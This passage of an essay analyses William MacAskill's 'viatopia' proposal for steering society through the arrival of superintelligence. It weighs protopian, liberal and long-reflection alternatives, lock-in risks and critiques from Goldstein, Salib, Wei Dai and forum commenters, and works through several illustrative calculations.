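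Simulations also cannot determine what a society should aim for. One modeller may score a society by its equality and another by its output, so the same run could count as a success or a failure. Popper's first premise, that there is no scientific way to choose ends, applies to simulated utopias as well as real ones.

Finally, most of this work compares societies once they are established. Oswald says that researchers have hardly explored how a society would get from the present to a utopia. In Gaus's landscape, this is like knowing the height of society 8 without knowing what people would have to live through in societies 5 and 6 to get there.

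## Aiming at an intermediate state instead of an end-state

In Gaus's landscape, people choose between a small improvement nearby and a distant peak whose height they can only guess. MacAskill thinks they should first find a place from which they can see more. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares them to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and survey the terrain. He argues that people can likewise work out what would put humanity in a good position to reach an excellent future, even if they cannot yet describe that future. He calls this intermediate position *viatopia*, meaning "by way of this place". A society that reaches it is "on track for a near-best future", whether or not anyone knows what that future will be.

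In Gaus's landscape, a society's height represents how just it is, whereas in MacAskill's it represents how well placed the society is to reach a good future. A happy, prosperous society would rank low in MacAskill's landscape if it had stopped asking whether it was making a terrible mistake. An anxious society that spent a tenth of its income on inspecting laboratories might rank high.

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), the EA Forum version of the essay, defines a viatopia more strictly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. If the best feasible outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.95 and a 40% chance of extinction qualifies, because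 its expected value is 0.57. A society that is certain to end up at 0.6 also qualifies, even though it will never reach a near-best future, so the two definitions do not quite match.

The illustrative figures in *Better Futures* give today's society an expected value of 0.08, far too low for a viatopia. But if the easygoing liberal is right, and the chance of survival and the average value of surviving futures are both 80%, the expected value is 0.64 and people already live in a viatopia. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, MacAskill accepted that the idea is not very interesting on this view, because people would probably get there anyway.

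### Why not solve one problem at a time?

MacAskill would reject utopianism even if it did not risk the violence that worried Popper. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have confidently described scores of ideal societies that now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to find our own utopias just as abhorrent.

The futurist Kevin Kelly uses the word "protopia" for the opposite approach, in which a society keeps getting slightly better without heading for any final state. This is close to Popper's piecemeal engineering. In the wilderness, protopians would deal with each problem, such as running low on supplies, as it came up.

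MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he thinks it is not enough for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together and people will have to rank them. For example, they might speed up AI to cure diseases, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who focuses only on the most visible evils may choose the cures and neglect a less visible danger.

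The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, this is a near-term problem too. MacAskill replied that this problem is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism provides no way to judge that one problem matters much more than another.

Wiblin's objection is stronger than this reply suggests. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and extinction would kill eight billion people. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, but it would prevent more than that on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A follower of Popper could make this calculation without any vision of the future. But the calculation would leave out a permanent dictatorship that killed hardly anyone, or a law that made conscious software into property. Either might not seem urgent until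 it was too late to change, so MacAskill's argument is more convincing for risks like these than for extinction.

### The list, applied to one decision

Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill proposes *societal primary goods*, which would benefit a society whatever future its people aim for, and adds conditions that would help a society steer its future. He calls the whole list provisional and intends it to illustrate viatopia rather than define it.

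Suppose a government could delay the most advanced AI by five years. The items on the list point in different directions:

| Item on MacAskill's list | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Speed |
| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | Speed |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Delay, if rivals use the time to reach an agreement |
| Ability to gain from trade | Speed, if AI makes contracts easier to enforce |
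| Very low catastrophic risk | Delay, unless less careful developers catch up |
| Open options | Delay, because people can build superintelligence later but may be unable to undo it |
| Reflection on values, and debates that better arguments win | Delay, though AI advisers could help |
| Decisions that help people realise what they value | Delay, if people use the time to improve their institutions |
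| Enough stability to protect all this | Either, depending on who would hold power in the meantime |

The items have no weights, so counting rows can't show which choice is better. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that avoiding a permanently bad future matters even more than getting the near-term benefits quickly. This ranking follows from his formal definition, because five more years of disease would reduce the value of the whole future only slightly. Somebody who cared mainly about people alive today could accept every item on the list and still choose to move quickly.

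His own answer depends on the date. In February 2026 he opposed a pause on training new models, arguing that slower and less scrupulous developers would catch up while everyone kept buying chips. If a developer then broke the pause, AI could improve faster than before, because the pace depends on the available computing power. Limiting chips seemed more promising to him, though it would have some of the same drawbacks.

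But MacAskill would slow down once AI systems were doing AI research. He expects progress to be fastest and most dangerous then, and researchers could study systems only one generation behind the dangerous ones. He suggests that a panel of prominent scientists, including some sceptics, could announce that this point had come. Countries should then, in his view, hold an international convention. Seven months later, Amodei gave AI's growing skill at developing AI as a reason to slow down, which is close to MacAskill's condition.

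### Who should hold power in the meantime

In the comments on MacAskill's post, David Mathers notes that the list does not include anything about concentrated wealth or power. In the interview, MacAskill made the distribution of power his first question about any viatopia. He also asked which beings should have power, when society should make its biggest decisions, and by what procedure.

Some people who worry about catastrophe want very few actors to have dangerous technology. Suppose each actor with it runs a 1% risk of destroying civilisation. Civilisation then has a 99% chance of surviving with one actor and about a 61% chance with fifty. If futures in which civilisation survives under one actor are worth, on average, 5% as much as the best future, having fifty actors is better only if it raises that average above about 8%.

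MacAskill thinks spreading power would greatly improve the futures in which humanity survives. He argues that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view, and that people like Stalin and Mao are worse than a ruler picked at random. Absolute rulers also rarely hear the objections that might change their minds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests buying military AI from several providers, having several branches of government oversee it, and giving citizens superintelligent advisers. But MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his biggest worry about widely distributed power is extortion, which could cancel the gains from trade.

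### What the later essays add

MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page covers his work up to April 2026. No later title there contains the word "viatopia", but several essays develop parts of the list.

Five of them, all dated 26 January, are about international control of advanced AI. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), MacAskill argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but a coalition is unlikely to lose all its democracies. If each of five countries had an independent 10% chance, the risk of losing all five would be one in 100,000. The actual risk would be higher, because AI could weaken voters in all five countries at the same time.

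A February essay with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor is about *moral public goods*, such as the end of poverty, which many people value slightly. Suppose a thousand rich people each value a pound given to the poor at one penny. None will give a pound alone. But if they all agree to give one, the poor receive £1,000, which each donor values at £10. A society that is good at making such agreements could achieve things that hardly anyone would pay for individually.

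In March, MacAskill and Davidson wrote about the character of AI systems. If these systems advise billions of people, the systems' habits will affect how well people reflect. He wants them to help users examine their values instead of simply obeying, but not to preach a particular moral theory.

MacAskill's April essay, on what he calls the *saturation view*, concerns the end-state itself. On this view, variety is valuable, so each further copy of a life adds less than the one before. If every copy added half as much as the last, a million copies of the best possible life would be worth less than two such lives. Three quite different lives, each 70% as good, would be worth more than the million copies. Similarly, a society that let all but one culture die out would lose something even if it kept the best one. MacAskill does not claim that the view is correct, and he dislikes its implication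 that additional suffering of a familiar kind matters less and less.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a viatopia, the *long reflection*, predates the term. Ord described it in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill did so in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a flourishing society would be, and only then take irreversible steps such as spreading across the stars. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that this process would be worth spending many centuries on.

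The reflection works only if everyone holds back. One company that launched settlers towards other stars could end it for everybody, so some authority would have to watch anyone able to do this. A defender can point to Antarctica, where countries have agreed, without a world government, not to mine or build military bases. But claiming a galaxy would be much more tempting than mining under the ice.

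In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy by a philosopher and a law professor, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also object that economic growth would change society radically while people were still deciding how it should change. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. They conclude that a reflection of that length would have to block even modest growth. That conclusion seems too strong, because a country can grow richer without doing anything irreversible. However, richer people would find it easier to build starships in secret, so the ban would become harder to enforce every century.

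Waiting could also lead to deaths, even if medicine continued during the reflection. If the best cures required superintelligence and people postponed building it, a ten-year delay could lead to up to 600 million deaths. MacAskill now says that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. That would shorten the wait, but people would have to build superintelligence safely before the reflection started.

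Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that does the whole reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people find strange. Forcing people to obey its conclusions would be illiberal. Goldstein and Salib suspect that the AI would persuade few people if it were only allowed to argue for them. It could still help by pointing out factual mistakes and contradictions, which people could check for themselves.

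The reflection might never end, because nobody could prove that the best arguments had already been found. The authority that enforced it would also have a reason to prolong it. A deadline would prevent endless reflection, but it might make people choose too early. One reader of Forethought's newsletter would prefer a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer and stays open to improvement.

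Goldstein and Salib also suggest that liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries, and ask what the proposal would add. No liberal society has promised to postpone irreversible steps, and the proposal would add that promise.

### How early choices could last

People only need to protect their options if they could lose them for good. If societies always recovered from their mistakes, a bad start to the age of superintelligence would matter for a few centuries at most. History is *path-dependent* when early events, even accidental ones, affect what happens much later, and lock-in is the extreme case.

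In "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could make early choices last by giving people more control over the future and by reducing disruption. Rulers could have loyal AI enforce their laws, and could design the minds of the next generation to agree with them. Their rule would also face less disruption, because a world government would have no foreign enemies, and at technological maturity hardly any inventions would be left to make.

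He also writes of a "lock-in escape velocity". A regime can last forever if each method it uses to stay in power works until it finds a better one. A government with a constant 1% chance of falling each year has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But if the annual risk starts at 1% and better technology halves it every decade, the government has about an 82% chance of never falling.

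Goldstein and Salib doubt that early advantages last. Marx expected capital to accumulate in a few hands until the system broke down, but wages rose instead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge head starts in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell resources to people who can use them better, inventors find substitutes for whatever owners hoard, and governments break up monopolies.

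These examples are good evidence about companies less powerful than their government, but weaker evidence about the first government to control superintelligence, since nobody could break it up. Inventors also couldn't weaken the owner of the galaxies by producing a substitute if that owner didn't need customers.

Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle says that anyone who wants to improve humanity's long-term prospects should make reducing existential risk their overwhelming priority. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reply that the principle assumes nearly every future is either almost worthless or almost the best possible. They argue that people could also change the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

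One of MacAskill's remedies is to make commitments explicitly temporary. A treaty on space could expire after thirty years, for example, when people might understand the issues better. But whoever had gained most from those thirty years would have the most power over the new treaty.

### Can people tell that they are on track?

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's example of a teenager suggests an answer. She has no idea what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Sen's point about comparisons also helps, since people can know, without knowing who committed a crime, that a court that takes bribes is less likely to find the truth than an honest one.

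The programmer Wei Dai thinks MacAskill assumes too much in hoping that better arguments will win. He writes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks AI may make this worse. In his view, solving the problem requires a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone accepts it.

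Unanimity is a very high standard. Scientists have made progress without agreeing on a philosophy of science. However, they can often settle a dispute with an experiment, and nobody has an experiment to show whether a world of bliss is better than a world of wisdom.

Some items on the list would not suit everyone either. Fernando and colleagues found people whose ideal society is primitivist, and such people may not want greater technological capability. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that some religious believers would find it abhorrent even to consider another view. The list therefore contains goods that most people want, though they are not useful for every possible aim.

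MacAskill's formal definition depends even more on the destination, because nobody can tell whether a society has half the value of the best feasible outcome without some idea of that outcome. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested picturing a future that people would feel really good about and then asking how they might miss it. Viatopians can therefore still use imagined end-states to identify dangers, without having to build them.

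### Stable and open at once

The list includes both keeping options open and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn a viatopia. MacAskill uses the convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 to show that these are compatible. A few dozen men debated for a summer and fixed procedures that let later generations experiment and change their minds. He calls this locking in a method that does not involve lock-in.

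The convention also shows the danger, because its members fixed some of their own interests along with the method, and slaves had no vote on either. The members barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and put that clause beyond amendment until then. Congress banned the imports in 1808, but it took a civil war to end slavery. The Constitution also guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate, which no amendment can take away without that state's consent.

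A society of many communities faces the same tension at its borders. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) compares such societies by how well each community preserves its culture and how easily people and ideas can cross between them. If the borders are too open, one aggressive culture could replace all the others. If every community seals itself off, each can become a small lock-in that its members cannot leave. Even a world of pleasant communities could stop improving if nothing led people to learn from the better ones. Ramsahoye prefers borders open enough for movement and moral progress but strong enough to prevent a takeover. This does not settle who decides whether the spread of a popular new idea is moral progress or a takeover.

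### Whether markets and elections already do the job

MacAskill warns that without a positive vision, people would get whatever market and geopolitical forces produce. Goldstein and Salib trust markets more, provided that democracies correct market failures. They argue that nobody in the nineteenth century could have planned for coal miners' descendants to become ultrasound technicians, but liberal institutions brought this about anyway. They acknowledge that a liberal society may be one kind of viatopia.

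They object mainly to the 50% threshold. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum and an 80% chance of one worth nothing. Alternatively, people could keep markets and democracy and be sure of 45%. The coup has an expected value of just 10%, but it is the only option that could produce a formal viatopia, so they are unsure which strategy MacAskill's view recommends.

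Aiming for viatopia does not have to mean choosing the coup. MacAskill defines viatopia by expected value, so a society that has just chosen democracy is at 45%, close to the 50% threshold, while one that has just chosen the coup is at 10%. The example does show that the threshold is arbitrary, since a society at 51% is hardly better than one at 49%, and nobody should take a big risk to cross it.

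Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Ord points out that billions of people could still be poor in such an outcome, and that a good result may depend on a massive transfer of wealth. Goldstein and Salib include taxes and transfers in their proposal. But markets respond to people who have money, so animals and digital minds without property would depend on voters to protect them. Markets also undersupply moral public goods that people want only slightly.

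Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes. If each AI had a vote, for instance, whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election. They consider limiting AIs' share of the vote, restricting how fast AIs may reproduce, or excluding AIs that only do what their owners want. A society would have to adopt such rules before AI voters outnumbered human ones. The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, because MacAskill wants people to prepare for early decisions of this kind.

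### Would anyone want to go there?

Karnofsky found that abstract utopias leave readers uninspired, and viatopia is more abstract than most. Wiblin asked whether it was trivially obvious that people should get into a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that the idea is "not the most substantive thing" and called it a framework for organising thought. He thinks it still rules out plans such as making an AI classical utilitarian and handing the world over to it, or rushing to superintelligence for the cures it could bring.

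A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects to the word "we" in such proposals, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion MacAskill wants. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thinks the priority should be to delay such a dangerous transition, and that offering a positive vision of it may give people the wrong idea. Jonas Hallgren replies that people find it easier to work towards something specific than to follow an instruction not to act.

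People can want much of what is on the list without caring about viatopia or moral philosophy. Most want to avoid war and have enough to live on. Wiblin compares the idea to founding a country, where people who disagree about the laws may still agree on how to make them. Each group accepts a fair procedure partly because it fears losing under an unfair one.

A viatopia would most need the cooperation of any government or company that expects to win the race to superintelligence, but such an actor has the least reason to join. It would be easier to persuade while it was still unsure of winning. That is a reason to agree on procedures early, even though people will know less about the future then.
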